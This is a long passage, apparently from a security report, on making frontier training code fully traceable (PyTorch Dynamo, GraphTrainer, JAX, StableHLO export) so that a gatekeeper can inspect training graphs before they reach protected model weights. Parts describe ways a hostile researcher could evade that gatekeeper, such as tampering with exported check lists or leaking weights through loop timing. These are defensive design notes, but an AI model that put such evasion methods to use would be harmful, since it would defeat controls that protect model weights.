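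The best evidence on frontier code comes from Dynamo's developers, who have worked with several frontier training frameworks that they don't name. In PyTorch's *Toward Agent-Friendly Dynamo* (2026), they sort the problems they met into four groups:

- Dynamo lacked support for parts of Python. It could call a `functools.partial` object (a function with some arguments already filled in) but could not hash one, which Python needs to do to use it as a dictionary key.
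- Error messages were too vague for users to find the fault in their own code.
- Dynamo had bugs. It assumed, for example, that the code behind an object's property was always a plain function, and one framework used a `functools.partial` there.
- Dynamo worked poorly with other parts of PyTorch, including custom backward passes, hooks that run when a gradient arrives, and FSDP2, which splits a model's weights across GPUs.

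Engineers can close most of these gaps, but the gaps are ordinary enough that a laboratory could have thousands of lines of sensible Python that hit one. One of the frameworks kept torch.compile on all the time, even during development, so at least one frontier team already works in a way that resembles a graph-only policy. Its users had trouble mainly with the error messages, which were less specific than Python's own.

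To close the Python gaps, the developers are rebuilding Dynamo to follow the internal structure of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. After four to six weeks of this work, the share of CPython's tests that passed with `fullgraph=True` rose from 38% to 45%. The tests cover many features that training code rarely uses, so the pass rate doesn't show how much training code Dynamo can capture. It suggests, though, that programmers will keep finding unsupported features for some time. The rebuild does not address the fourth group of problems, which is about as large as the Python gaps, according to PyTorch.

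AI coding agents may make graph breaks easier to fix. When Dynamo's developers asked Claude to fix a break involving Python's enumerated types, it quickly produced a patch that changed too much code and kept failing automated tests. The developers blame Dynamo's irregular structure more than the agent, and they now use agents for much of the work of rebuilding it. In May 2026, PyTorch's *Dynamo* development log also announced a set of instructions that helps agents find the cause of a graph break and propose a fix. A laboratory could use such an agent on its own training code, where the fix is often a local rewrite that doesn't require changing Dynamo.

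### GraphTrainer and whole-step capture

GraphTrainer, an experimental part of TorchTitan, is PyTorch's most direct attempt to put a large training step into one graph. TorchTitan is PyTorch's codebase for training large models. Its official repository lists support for splitting training data and weights, individual matrix operations, groups of layers, or long sequences across GPUs, and reports performance on up to 512 GPUs. GraphTrainer supports less than TorchTitan as a whole.

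With ordinary torch.compile, the forward and backward passes usually end up in separate graphs, and the optimizer often stays outside both. GraphTrainer records all three in a single FX graph, together with the collectives (the operations GPUs use to exchange data). It then rearranges the graph to make it run faster. A strict policy would require this kind of whole-step graph, although GraphTrainer's developers want it for performance.

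One argument for using a compiler in large-scale training is consistency. Each GPU in a distributed job normally has its own process, which compiles the model separately, and all the processes have to make the same choices. If one recompiles and the others don't, they can wait for its data until the job times out. In a conference keynote, PyTorch (2026) proposed compiling once, on a single GPU or even a CPU, and sending the result to every process. This works only if the compiler can first capture the full model.

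They also argue that a compiler can plan better when it has the whole step. Training stores many activations from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, and moving some of them to the CPU in the meantime can save GPU memory. Eager code can do this, but it decides tensor by tensor as the step runs. With the full graph, the compiler can choose which tensors to move and start copying each one back before the backward pass needs it.

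PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) tested this on eight H100 GPUs. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two dense models (which use all their weights for every token), GraphTrainer cut peak memory by 10% and throughput by less than 1%. When it cut peak memory by 33% on Llama and 38% on Qwen3, throughput fell by about 20%. The results stayed identical to the last bit. The method helped less with DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, where it moved 6.8 GB to CPU memory, compared with 28.8 GB for Qwen3.

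These gains don't prove that frontier training needs a compiler. ezyang acknowledges "stiff competition" from eager frameworks such as Megatron, whose programmers write every optimization by hand. He also lists custom systems that reuse PyTorch's tracers but apply their own optimizations. These systems are a good sign for a graph-only policy, because some teams already find it worthwhile to trace large training programs.

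GraphTrainer's coverage has grown quickly. The April 2026 keynote described a preview that supported Llama 3, with an example that split both the data and the matrix operations across eight GPUs. PyTorch's *Making PT2 Symbolic Tracing Reliable for Distributed Workloads* (2026) reports that by July, GraphTrainer could trace a full DeepSeek-V3 training step with the experts spread across GPUs and batch size and sequence length left as symbols.

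That trace required 11 fixes to PyTorch, including its code for matrix multiplication, attention, sharding and communication. Without them, some parts hard-coded a size without warning, which made the graph valid for only one batch shape, and others stopped the trace with an error even though the graph could have expressed the operation. Compiler maintainers made the fixes. A laboratory that invents a new kind of layer might run into similar faults and would need staff who could repair PyTorch itself. At least one fix works only with non-strict tracing, and ordinary Dynamo still rejects the same input.

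There is little evidence from large-scale training. The offloading test must have used a smaller version of DeepSeek-V3, because the full model's 671 billion parameters would need about 1.3 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format, and the test's eight GPUs had 768 gigabytes in total. PyTorch's accounts of GraphTrainer don't include a run that splits groups of layers across GPUs, as many of the largest training jobs do. The keynote lists support for unevenly split tensors and for code that runs on only one GPU, such as logging, as future work.

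They also don't compare GraphTrainer's speed with an eager run of the same model. The nearest comparison is for ordinary torch.compile in TorchTitan. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that ten training steps on a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 157 seconds without compilation and 103 seconds with it, while startup for the whole system rose from 24 to 79 seconds. Training was about 1.5 times as fast, in line with the 1.5 to 2 times that ezyang calls typical. The eager version was not a hand-tuned frontier system, so a lab moving from Megatron-style code shouldn't expect the same gain.

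A few researchers already accept the restriction that a strict policy would impose. *Piper* (2026), a system for distributed training, uses Dynamo but requires a fully traceable model because it must split the complete graph into pieces before scheduling them. A team that makes a new codebase fully traceable from the start avoids most of the conversion work. Converting an existing framework could easily take months, and is most likely to stall on mixture-of-experts routing and hand-written communication.

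GraphTrainer's precompilation also comes close to the workflow that a graph-only policy needs, since one machine prepares the training step and the others only run it. But it falls short on security. The first machine sends out compiled code, whereas a gatekeeper would want the FX graph. Also, in the keynote's example, every GPU still runs TorchTitan's ordinary Python training program, which loads and calls the compiled step and has direct access to the weights. To enforce the policy, the laboratory would have to replace that program with a small trusted one that accepts only approved graphs.

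## Writing the training step in JAX

JAX programmers write code to be traced from the start, whereas PyTorch's compiler has to recover graphs from code written for eager execution. JAX operations also run eagerly by default, but when a researcher wraps a function in `jax.jit`, JAX traces the whole function and passes the result to the XLA compiler. If the tracer reaches a line it can't record, it raises an error, much as `torch.compile` does with `fullgraph=True`, and the function won't run until somebody rewrites the line. A laboratory that already trains in JAX has therefore done much of the rewriting that a strict graph-only policy would require.

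### A complete step

The step below trains the two-layer network from the first section. It adds dropout, a common technique that sets some values to zero at random during training, so the step also needs random numbers.

```python
def loss_fn(weights, x, target, key):
    hidden = jax.nn.sigmoid(x @ weights["W1"])
    keep = jax.random.bernoulli(key, 0.9, hidden.shape)
    hidden = jnp.where(keep, hidden / 0.9, 0)
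    output = jax.nn.sigmoid(hidden @ weights["W2"])
    return jnp.mean((output - target) ** 2)

@jax.jit
def train_step(weights, momentum, key, x, target, rate):
    key, dropout_key = jax.random.split(key)
    loss, grads = jax.value_and_grad(loss_fn)(
        weights, x, target, dropout_key)
    momentum = jax.tree.map(lambda m, g: 0.9 * m + g, momentum, grads)
    weights = jax.tree.map(lambda w, m: w - rate * m, weights, momentum)
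    return weights, momentum, key, loss
```

`weights` is a dictionary holding W1 and W2. `momentum` is the optimizer's state, a decaying sum of past gradients with one number per weight. `key` works like a seed for the random numbers. `jax.value_and_grad` computes the loss and its gradients together, and `jax.tree.map` applies a function to every array in a dictionary.

The training step takes all its inputs as arguments and returns everything it updates. In the outer loop sketched earlier, the handle `state` would stand for the weights, the momentum and the key, and the loop would read only the loss.

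### The rules and their costs

JAX's transformations are designed for pure functions, which JAX's *The Sharp Bits* defines as functions that receive all their input through their parameters and return all their output as results. A PyTorch model is an object that stores its own weights, and the optimizer changes them in place. Moving such code to JAX means passing all changing state in and out by hand, which gets tedious for layers that keep running statistics or caches. A gatekeeper benefits because the argument list shows all the state that the step updates.

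If the function reads an array that isn't one of its arguments, the tracer copies that array into the graph as a constant rather than an input. A researcher who kept a proxy model's weights in a global variable would therefore submit a graph that contains the proxy's weights and doesn't use the protected ones.

Randomness follows the same rule. PyTorch has a hidden random-number generator whose state changes after each use, whereas a JAX key always produces the same numbers. `train_step` therefore splits its key into two new ones, uses one for dropout and returns the other for the next step. If the loop didn't pass the new key back in, dropout would zero the same positions at every step (given a constant batch size). JAX's *Errors* describes a checker that catches reused keys, but researchers have to turn it on. In return, a run that restarts from a saved key repeats the same random choices,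 although a fixed key may give different numbers in different JAX versions, according to JAX's *API compatibility*.

JAX arrays are also immutable. The line `x[0] = 5` fails, so the programmer writes `x = x.at[0].set(5)` to get a new array with one changed entry. This mainly adds rewriting work. It need not use more memory because, according to JAX's documentation, the compiler makes the change in place inside a compiled function if nothing else uses the old array.

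The rules about values and shapes take longer to learn. During tracing, Python code can use `x.shape` but not the numbers in `x`. If Python needs the value of an argument, such as the number of layers, the programmer marks it as static so that the tracer receives the actual value. JAX's *Tracing* shows how easily values known during tracing get mixed up with values that aren't. Its example flattens an array by multiplying the dimensions to get the new size. With NumPy, the multiplication happens during tracing and gives a plain integer. With `jax.numpy`, the multiplication becomes part of the graph, so its result isn't available yet and the reshape fails. JAX programs usually import both libraries for this reason.

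Selecting the positive entries of an array breaks the graph in PyTorch and raises an error in a compiled JAX function. A function that only sums these entries can instead replace the others with zeros, which keeps the array's size unchanged.

JAX traces and compiles a function again whenever a shape, number type or static argument changes. Compiling takes time but can make the function run much faster. In JAX's *Just-in-time compilation*, an activation function applied to a million numbers takes 6.9 milliseconds uncompiled and 0.66 compiled. But accidental recompilation is slow. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine, 2026) reports a program that recompiled on every run, taking about 290 seconds each time, because its functions had captured Python numbers that kept changing. After the fix, finding the stored compiled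 version took 0.3 seconds.

A final batch with fewer examples would make JAX recompile `train_step` and produce a new graph for the gatekeeper to inspect, so a team would probably pad its batches to a few approved sizes.

### Three mistakes and their symptoms

The function below looks reasonable to someone used to eager code, but it breaks the rules in three places.

```python
count = 0
history = []

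@jax.jit
def careless_loss(weights, x, target, key):
    global count
    count = count + 1            # side effect
    loss = loss_fn(weights, x, target, key)
    history.append(loss)         # leaked value
    if loss > 10:                # branch on a traced value
        loss = loss / 10
    return loss
```

The first call stops at the `if` with a `TracerBoolConversionError`, for the same reason that Dynamo breaks the graph there. The error message gives the line and the arguments that the missing value depends on. For a small branch like this one, `jnp.where(loss > 10, loss / 10, loss)` is a simple replacement that calculates both results and selects one. The next section covers larger branches and loops.

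Researchers can miss this error during testing. When `jax.grad` runs outside `jax.jit`, its placeholders carry the actual numbers, so the `if` works and the gradients are correct. The same code fails under `jax.jit`. Submission software should therefore trace the function on the researcher's machine, so they can fix the line immediately.

With the branch repaired, the function runs without errors and returns the right loss, but `count` is wrong. In a fresh session it is still 1 after a thousand calls, because Python executed the line that updates it only while tracing. Similarly, when a function reads a global setting, the tracer records the current value, and later changes to the setting have no effect. Lahlou and colleagues had this problem with model parameters stored as global variables. Their AI agents spent three sessions and tried two repairs that failed before diagnosing it and a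 related fault in how modules imported their parameters.

The list `history` has one entry, a placeholder that was meaningful only during the trace. In JAX's terminology, this is a leaked value. An `UnexpectedTracerError` appears only when later code tries to use the entry, possibly in a different file. The message shows where the program created the value but not where it leaked. JAX has an optional leak checker that raises an error earlier, when the function returns. The fix is to return the loss from the function and append it to the list in the outer loop.

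### Gradients and batches from the same trace

JAX derives gradients by adding a backward pass to the recorded operations, as in the first section's example. Schneider and Mikulik explain in *Just In Time Compilation with JAX* that JAX first converts a function to a jaxpr, then applies its transformations to the jaxpr.

Batching works in a similar way. A researcher can write a function that multiplies a single example's three measurements by the 3 by 5 matrix W1, then wrap it in `jax.vmap`. JAX replaces each operation with a version that handles a stack of examples, so for four examples the product becomes a 4 by 3 matrix times W1. Applying `vmap` to a gradient function gives a separate gradient for each example, and the four gradients for W1 form a 4 by 3 by 5 tensor. The batched computation is still a list of ordinary tensor operations, so a gatekeeper needs no special rules for it.

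In JAX, a graph normally covers the whole training step. `train_step` calls `value_and_grad` inside the compiled function and updates the weights a few lines later, so one trace records the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. PyTorch's developers had to build GraphTrainer to get the same result.

JAX doesn't require researchers to write code this way, though. When a loop is hard to rewrite, JAX's *jit compilation* suggests compiling only its body and running the loop itself in ordinary Python. Such code would need a piecewise policy.

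### Exporting the step to StableHLO

A graph-only policy needs a file that one machine can produce and another can inspect and run, and JAX's export library, `jax.export`, produces such a file. The researcher supplies the function and a placeholder for each argument, so exporting requires no weights. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* describes how to save the result and run it later. The file runs without the original program and can be exported on a machine that lacks the type of accelerator that will run it.

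The file contains the computation in StableHLO, a format that XLA accepts. StableHLO can be read as text, which shows operations such as `stablehlo.add` and the shape of every tensor. The file also records the inputs and outputs, the supported types of hardware, the number of devices, how the arrays are distributed across them, and any side effects. The protected side could check the operations against its permitted list and then compile the program itself, without running any of the researcher's Python.

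JAX's compatibility guarantee covers running an exported file on versions up to six months newer than the one that produced it, but only up to three weeks older. The machines in a weight enclave will probably run an older version than the researchers do, because the SL5 draft requires testing and signing all their software. Researchers who upgrade JAX the day a new version comes out could soon be exporting graphs that the enclave isn't guaranteed to run. The simplest solution is for researchers to export with the enclave's version and wait for new features.

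Exported files are also tied to a device mesh, the named grid into which JAX organises its accelerators. Since version 0.9.0, released in January 2026, the mesh used to run a file has to match the one used to export it, including the names of its axes. Previously, according to the JAX release notes, only the number of devices had to match. A team that rearranges its cluster may therefore have to export its training step again, even if the mathematics hasn't changed.

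JAX can't export code that `jax.jit` can't trace, but a gatekeeper would still have to reject programs that call back into Python. Hand-written kernels are a bigger problem for a frontier laboratory. They appear in StableHLO as custom calls, which refer to code outside the standard set of operations. The compatibility guarantee doesn't cover custom calls for kernels written in Pallas, JAX's own kernel language. The export function also runs some safety checks, but the caller can disable them. Although the exported file lists the disabled checks, a hostile researcher could alter that list, so a gatekeeper shouldn't rely on it.

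Researchers also have to finish transforming a function before they export it. After reloading, the function still supports reverse-mode differentiation, the usual way to compute gradients, if the file includes it. It doesn't support `vmap` or forward-mode differentiation, which calculates derivatives from inputs to outputs. This hardly matters for a finished training step, but it would matter to someone who wanted to reuse an approved forward pass in a new experiment.

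### Wrong numbers without an error

A step can follow every rule and still give wrong results because of a compiler bug. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes such bugs on TPUs, Google's accelerators, including several that AI agents found and fixed. In one, the tangent of a complex number came out as "not a number" when the imaginary part exceeded about 44, because an intermediate result overflowed. Few language models need that function. A bug listed in *TensorBound* (2026) is more worrying because it affects `jnp.maximum`, which returns the larger of two values and is common in neural networks. On GPUs, the compiler could compute one input twice with different rounding, which made part of the gradient disappear without warning.

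It isn't clear whether JAX has more or fewer of these bugs than PyTorch. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) searched public bug trackers for reports of wrong results that arise when a framework reuses compiled code. Of the 135 reports it collected before filtering, 77 were about PyTorch and 27 were about JAX, but PyTorch has far more users.

Even without bugs, a submitted graph may not produce exactly the same results as its eager original. JAX doesn't guarantee identical numerical results across versions or types of hardware, or between the compiled and uncompiled forms of a function. Tests that compare the graph with the original therefore need a tolerance, and a small real error may fall within it.

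### Porting existing code

A laboratory with a PyTorch codebase could move to JAX instead of removing every graph break. The most direct evidence on how hard this is comes from *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI coding agents 63 PyTorch repositories to rewrite in JAX. Most of the repositories had roughly 15 to 20 modules. Forty-five of the tasks involved fine-tuning with LoRA, and 18 involved running finished models. Each agent had three hours and one H100 GPU. The researchers then ran the new code on a machine without PyTorch and compared its outputs, gradients and training behaviour with the original's.

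The best standard setup, the OpenCode agent with Claude Opus 5, scored 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reference ports by the benchmark's creators scored 0.980. The agent scored 0.927 on structural checks (interfaces and independence from PyTorch) but only 0.670 on numerical agreement. Reinforcement learning was the hardest kind of training to port. The setup scored 0.597 on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, compared with 0.807 on ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

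The reference scores suggest that JAX can express these programs and that the agents' mistakes account for most of the gap. A lab could also spend much longer than three hours on each module. However, the benchmark includes no pretraining or multi-machine code, so it leaves out the hardest parts of a frontier codebase.

In an earlier study, *Learning Bug Context for PyTorch-to-JAX Translation with LLMs*, Phan, Vu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini translate 20 small PyTorch exercises and hired two developers to correct the results. This produced 163 pairs of bugs and fixes, about eight per program. The team chose a cheap, weak model partly because it would make more mistakes, so the count is a poor guide to what a port would involve today.

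Lahlou and colleagues show more clearly what faults can remain after a port appears to work. Their agents translated a 19,000-line Fortran model of how plants and soil exchange heat, water and carbon with the air. The JAX version matched the Fortran outputs, but its gradients were still faulty. Correcting them took 48 bug fixes over an estimated 46 agent sessions. The agents fixed 81% of the bugs on the first attempt, and people spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours supervising.

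The largest group, 17 bugs, came from `jnp.where`, the function that replaces a Python branch. For example, `jnp.where(x > 0, jnp.sqrt(x), 0)` correctly returns zero when `x` is zero, but the backward pass still goes through the square root, whose slope at zero is infinite. It multiplies that slope by zero, because the forward pass didn't select that branch, and gets "not a number", which can spread through the rest of the gradient. The agents fixed these bugs by keeping `x` slightly above zero. Another nine bugs gave zero or wrong gradients because a parameter never reached the trace, for example because the code had converted it to an ordinary Python number.

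The `where` problem also occurs in PyTorch. A climate model contains more unusual mathematics than a transformer, but removing graph breaks by hand in PyTorch means replacing branches with `where`, so a team that stays with PyTorch should test for the same fault.

In both projects, the original program was useful for testing the port. Lahlou and colleagues checked each module against saved Fortran results before moving on. Feng and colleagues built a system that repeatedly runs the PyTorch original beside the port and uses the differences to guide the next round of edits. With Claude Opus 5, the system reached 0.723, the highest score in the study. When OpenCode continued editing for a second round without the system, 22 of the 63 ports got worse, compared with 2 when it used the system. A laboratory that moves to JAX should keep its PyTorch code working until the port is finished.

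## Expressing branches and loops that depend on data

Replacing a branch with `jnp.where` works well when both results can be computed quickly and safely. Larger branches, and loops that stop when a computed number reaches some value, need operations that put the choice itself into the graph. JAX and PyTorch both have such operations, though PyTorch still labels most of its own as prototypes.

### Why a trace records only one path

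A tracer follows one run of a function, and one run takes only one side of each `if`. JAX and Dynamo can't trace past an `if` that depends on a tensor's values. A tracer that uses real example inputs can, but it may produce a wrong graph. In *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways*, thomasjpfan (2025) used TorchScript to trace a function that adds 10 to a tensor if none of its entries is negative and otherwise subtracts 10. The example input was 1, 2, 3. Given −1, −2, −3, the traced function returned 9, 8, 7 instead of −11, −12, −13. TorchScript had printed a warning, but the function ran without an error.

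Recording every path through a function isn't practical. PyTorch's *Control Flow Operators* explains that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches, so a function with twenty `if` statements in a row could have more than a million. The programmer therefore has to mark each choice that should stay in the graph.

Python's `and` evaluates its right-hand side only if the left-hand side is true, so `(x > 0) and (x < 3)` contains a hidden branch. JAX's *Control flow and logical operators with JIT* shows this expression failing in a compiled function. The replacement, `jnp.logical_and(x > 0, x < 3)`, always evaluates both sides.

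### Select, cond, while_loop and scan

| Operation | What runs | Gradients in JAX | Status in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select (`jnp.where`, `torch.where`) | Both alternatives | Yes | Standard operation |
| `cond` | One of two functions | Yes | Prototype |
| `while_loop` | One function, until a condition fails | Forward mode only | Prototype, documented for inference only |
| `scan` | One function, once per slice of an array | Yes | Prototype, may compile incorrectly |

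Select computes both alternatives and picks between them entry by entry. JAX requires the two to have the same shape and number type.

`cond` takes a condition, two functions and their inputs, and runs only the function the condition selects. JAX still traces both functions, so a Python error in a branch that would never run stops the trace, and `print` calls in both branches produce output. The two functions must return results of the same shape and type.

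PyTorch's *Control Flow* (2023) sets the same rule for `torch.cond`. The branches also can't change global variables, and they can overwrite their inputs only when gradient tracking is off. Earlier PyTorch documentation said `torch.cond` didn't support training, but the current page no longer includes that warning. In an exported program, each branch is a graph nested inside the main one, so a gatekeeper must check the nested graphs too. JAX can choose among more than two functions with `lax.switch`, and PyTorch recently announced a `torch.switch`.

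`while_loop` repeatedly applies a function to a carried value until a condition fails. The carried value must keep the same shape and type, so the loop can't append to a growing list. It can instead write into an array of some maximum length and count the filled entries. The PyTorch version also prohibits changing the carried tensors in place or returning an input without copying it.

Loops written with JAX's `lax.while_loop` can be slow on GPUs. A reply in the discussion *Status and workarounds for slow lax.while_loop on GPU* attributes this to the overhead of dispatching each iteration separately. This overhead matters much more when each iteration does a little arithmetic than when it runs a large model.

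`scan` applies a function to each slice of an array in order. At each step, the function takes the carried value and the next slice, and returns a new carried value and an output. At the end, `scan` returns the last carried value and the stacked outputs. The number of steps is known before the loop starts.

If a large model has a hundred layers with the same structure, the programmer can stack their weights and use `scan` to loop over the stack, so the graph contains the layer's operations only once. At fifty operations per layer, the gatekeeper and the compiler then process about 50 forward operations instead of 5,000. *Control Flow Operators in PyTorch* reports that rewriting loops with these operators reduces compile time and peak memory. However, the scan page of PyTorch's *Control Flow* (2026) warns of "miscompiles", which can mean wrong results, so a team should compare the scanned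 model with an unrolled one before relying on it.

### Skipping a bad update

One bad batch can produce very large or infinite gradients, and a single update with them can ruin a model. To prevent this, a training step can compute the gradient norm (the square root of the sum of the squared gradients) and skip the update if the norm is infinite or above a limit.

Gradient clipping, a common alternative, multiplies the gradients by the smaller of 1 and `limit / norm`. This is plain arithmetic and needs no branch, but it fails when a gradient is infinite, because the multiplier is then zero and zero times infinity gives "not a number".

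The code below uses the momentum optimizer from the JAX training step in the previous section.

```python
def global_norm(grads):
    return jnp.sqrt(sum(jnp.sum(g * g) for g in jax.tree.leaves(grads)))

def update(weights, momentum, grads, rate):
    momentum = jax.tree.map(lambda m, g: 0.9 * m + g, momentum, grads)
    weights = jax.tree.map(lambda w, m: w - rate * m, weights, momentum)
    return weights, momentum
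```

In ordinary Python, the skip is an `if`:

```python
if global_norm(grads) <= limit:
    weights, momentum = update(weights, momentum, grads, rate)
```

The comparison is false when the norm is infinite or "not a number", so it covers those cases as well as large finite norms. With select, the step always computes the update and then decides whether to keep it:

```python
ok = global_norm(grads) <= limit
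new = update(weights, momentum, grads, rate)
weights, momentum = jax.tree.map(
    lambda n, o: jnp.where(ok, n, o), new, (weights, momentum))
```

With `cond`, the step computes the update only if it is going to use it:

```python
def keep(weights, momentum, grads, rate):
    return weights, momentum

weights, momentum = jax.lax.cond(
    global_norm(grads) <= limit, update, keep,
    weights, momentum, grads, rate)
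```

Suppose a weight is 2, its momentum is 0.5 and its gradient is infinite. The select version computes a momentum of infinity and a weight of minus infinity, discards both, and returns 2 and 0.5. The `cond` version returns the same numbers without computing the infinite values. The `jnp.where` fault that spoiled gradients in the climate model doesn't arise here, because the backward pass has already finished.

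| | Python `if` | Select | `cond` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update arithmetic on a skipped step | None | All of it | None |
| What outside code must receive | True or False | Nothing | Nothing |
| Graphs per step | Two, or one if skipped | One | One |

`select` wastes very little computation. The momentum update takes four arithmetic operations per weight, while the forward and backward passes take roughly six per weight for every token, or six million per weight for a batch of a million tokens. All three versions have to run those passes to compute the norm. `cond` avoids the update only on skipped steps, which should be rare.

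Select may also be the better choice in PyTorch. According to PyTorch's documentation, a compiled `torch.cond` always returns new tensors when its condition isn't a constant, even if a branch overwrites its input. Putting the whole optimizer inside `torch.cond` might therefore require memory for a second copy of the weights and optimizer state. Applying `torch.where` to one tensor at a time should avoid most of that extra memory.

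The Python version needs a piecewise policy and reveals one bit per step to outside code. The other two versions reveal nothing unless the researcher has the graph return the condition, which most would do to log how often the run skips. With `cond`, someone who timed the steps closely might still detect a skip, because a skipped step takes slightly less computation.

A JAX team doesn't have to write any of this, because Optax, a library of JAX optimizers, has a wrapper called `apply_if_finite` that ignores updates containing infinities or "not a number". After a set number of consecutive bad updates, it accepts the next one even if it is also bad, so a run with a persistent fault fails visibly instead of continuing with unchanged parameters. Optax also has a test for large updates that compares the squared norm with a threshold, so limiting the norm to 10 requires a threshold of 100.

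### Gradients through a loop of unknown length

Training through a `while_loop` is harder because the backward pass needs values from every iteration. For example, a loop might keep squaring x while it is below 100. Starting from 2, it produces 4, 16 and 256, then stops. The slope of x² is 2x, so the slope of the whole loop is 4 × 8 × 32 = 1,024. The backward pass computes this product from the last iteration to the first, so it needs the stored inputs 16, 4 and 2. Starting from 1.1, the same loop runs six times and needs six stored values.

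JAX can't compute reverse-mode gradients through `while_loop`. Its stated reason is that XLA needs a limit on a program's memory use before the program runs. Reverse mode stores values from each iteration, so its memory use depends on the number of iterations, which isn't known in advance. Forward mode works because it multiplies the derivatives as the loop runs and keeps only the current product. But it needs a separate pass for each input, so training a model with a trillion weights this way would take a trillion passes per step.

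One solution is to fix a maximum length and use `scan`:

```python
def body(x, _):
    return jnp.where(x < 100, x * x, x), None

x, _ = jax.lax.scan(body, x, None, length=10)
```

Once x reaches 100, the remaining steps leave it unchanged. XLA can reserve space for ten values, and the gradient is correct if the loop would have finished within ten steps. Otherwise the result is wrong without any warning, so the code should also return whether the loop finished. (A start of 0.9 would never reach 100, and the original loop would run forever.)

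The bound also adds running time, because the program still spends time on any steps left after the loop has finished. In *google jax o1 forward computation requires potentially unbounded time to compute gradient*, a JAX user describes a loop that always stopped after eight steps. Raising the bound did not change the forward time, but the time to compute the gradient grew in proportion to the bound. The developers have since closed the issue, so current versions may do better, but it is still safer to set the bound close to the longest loop expected.

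The other solution is to recompute the loop's intermediate values. The program saves the starting value and the number of iterations, then reruns the loop to recover each value when the backward pass needs it. This uses a fixed amount of memory, but a loop of 1,000 iterations requires 499,500 extra iterations. If the number of iterations has a fixed bound, the program can save roughly every 32nd value and rerun one short stretch at a time. This stores about 63 values and adds no more than one extra forward run. JAX doesn't do this automatically for `while_loop`, so the programmer has to supply the backward pass.

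PyTorch can reserve memory while a program runs, which makes storing the values easier. Its developers have written a backward pass for `torch.while_loop` that stacks the carried values from all the iterations, then works back through the stack in a second loop. But the while-loop page of PyTorch's *Control Flow* (2026) still says that the operator supports only inference, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on it for training yet.

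Loops with a fixed count cause much less trouble. In an older JAX discussion, *Best practice*, a user computed the same sum with `scan` and with `fori_loop`, JAX's counted loop. The results matched, but only `scan` allowed reverse-mode gradients. According to JAX's current documentation, `fori_loop` also allows them if its start and end values are fixed during tracing.

### Why batching can run both branches

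`cond` loses its advantage when different examples in a batch need different branches. The GPU processes the batch as one tensor, and a single operation can't take both paths. Under `vmap`, if the condition varies between examples, JAX replaces the `cond` with a select, so every example goes through both branches.

Suppose a quick test sends one example in a hundred to a slow correction step. A program that processes a hundred examples one at a time runs the correction once, but `vmap` turns the branch into a select, so the batched program runs it on all hundred and discards 99 of the results. The select can also reintroduce the `jnp.where` problem, where the unselected branch produces NaN gradients.

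In JAX, the skipped update can normally stay a `cond` because there is one norm for the whole step. If a researcher used `vmap` to train eight small models side by side, there would be eight norms, and JAX would turn the `cond` into a select. In PyTorch, `torch.cond` accepts only a single condition, so a choice for each example needs `torch.where` from the start.

When the branches require a lot of compute, it can be better to sort the examples into groups and run each branch on its own group. The group sizes then depend on the data, which is the difficulty with mixture-of-experts routing.

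### Whether every computation fits

In principle, these operations can express any computation that fits in a fixed amount of memory. An array can hold an ordinary computer's memory, including the program and the number of the current instruction. Each pass of a `while_loop` reads that instruction, uses nested `cond` operations to choose what to do, and writes the result back to the array. The loop ends when it reaches a halt instruction. Real computers also have finite memory, so the array's fixed size excludes little of practical importance.

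The argument is correct but not much help to a laboratory, because a program run this way would be far too slow. It also applies only to computation on data already inside the graph, since tensor operations alone cannot open a file or start a compiler on another machine.

If the gatekeeper permits `while_loop`, a graph of harmless operations can carry out any calculation that fits in its memory, and the gatekeeper often can't tell beforehand whether the loop will end. With finite memory, it could find out in principle, because a loop that returns to an earlier state will repeat forever, but even a few hundred bits have far too many possible states to check. The protected side would therefore need a time limit. An attacker could also make the number of iterations depend on a weight and read the weight from the running time, even if the graph returned nothing. To prevent this, a strict gatekeeper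 might accept `scan` freely but require a `while_loop` to run for a fixed total time.

Recursion usually needs re-encoding. Some language models from before the transformer combined words along a sentence's grammatical tree with a function that called itself on each branch. For "the old dog", the function joins "old" and "dog", then joins "the" to the result. In a graph, the words can occupy rows 0 to 2 of an array and the joined phrases rows 3 and 4:

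```python
rows, lefts, rights = jnp.array([3, 4]), jnp.array([1, 0]), jnp.array([2, 3])

def body(values, node):
    row, left, right = node
    joined = combine(values[left], values[right])
    return values.at[row].set(joined), None

values, _ = jax.lax.scan(body, values, (rows, lefts, rights))
```

Ordinary Python can prepare the three lists in the outer loop, because the tree comes from the data, not the weights. If the model's outputs decide the shape of the tree, as in some search methods, the graph has to store the unfinished branches in an array with a maximum size.

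Other data structures need similar treatment. For example, a dictionary keyed by words can become an array indexed by word numbers. A call to an outside program has to move to the outer loop, unless it falls in the middle of a step. In that case it needs a piecewise policy, as the matching routine for object detection does.

Large-model training probably needs little of this re-encoding. A standard transformer applies a fixed sequence of layers to every batch, so `scan` fits it well, and skipped updates need only a select. Most of the models that Kashmira and colleagues tested had no graph breaks, at least in the forward pass. The harder cases at a frontier laboratory are likely to be mixture-of-experts routing, token generation, and reinforcement learning that calls external programs to grade answers, though the grading can stay in the outer loop.

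Smaller research projects are more likely to use recursive models, tree search, equation solvers with adaptive step sizes, and networks that vary how long they compute. The user who complained about slow loops in JAX works in scientific computing, and the user who reported the gradient problem still tended to use PyTorch for adaptive computation. A laboratory can rewrite the few loops in its main training step once, but a researcher trying out a new adaptive method might have to choose a bound, check the gradients and re-encode the data for each experiment.

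## Handling tensors whose size depends on data

The control-flow operations in the previous section all require results of a fixed shape. Frontier models also contain tensors whose size changes from one step to the next, and the tracer has to record operations on them before their sizes are known.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing is the most important source of tensors whose size depends on data. In each MoE layer, a small network called the router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. An expert might receive 900 tokens in one step and 1,500 in the next, and the size of its input tensor isn't known until the router has run.

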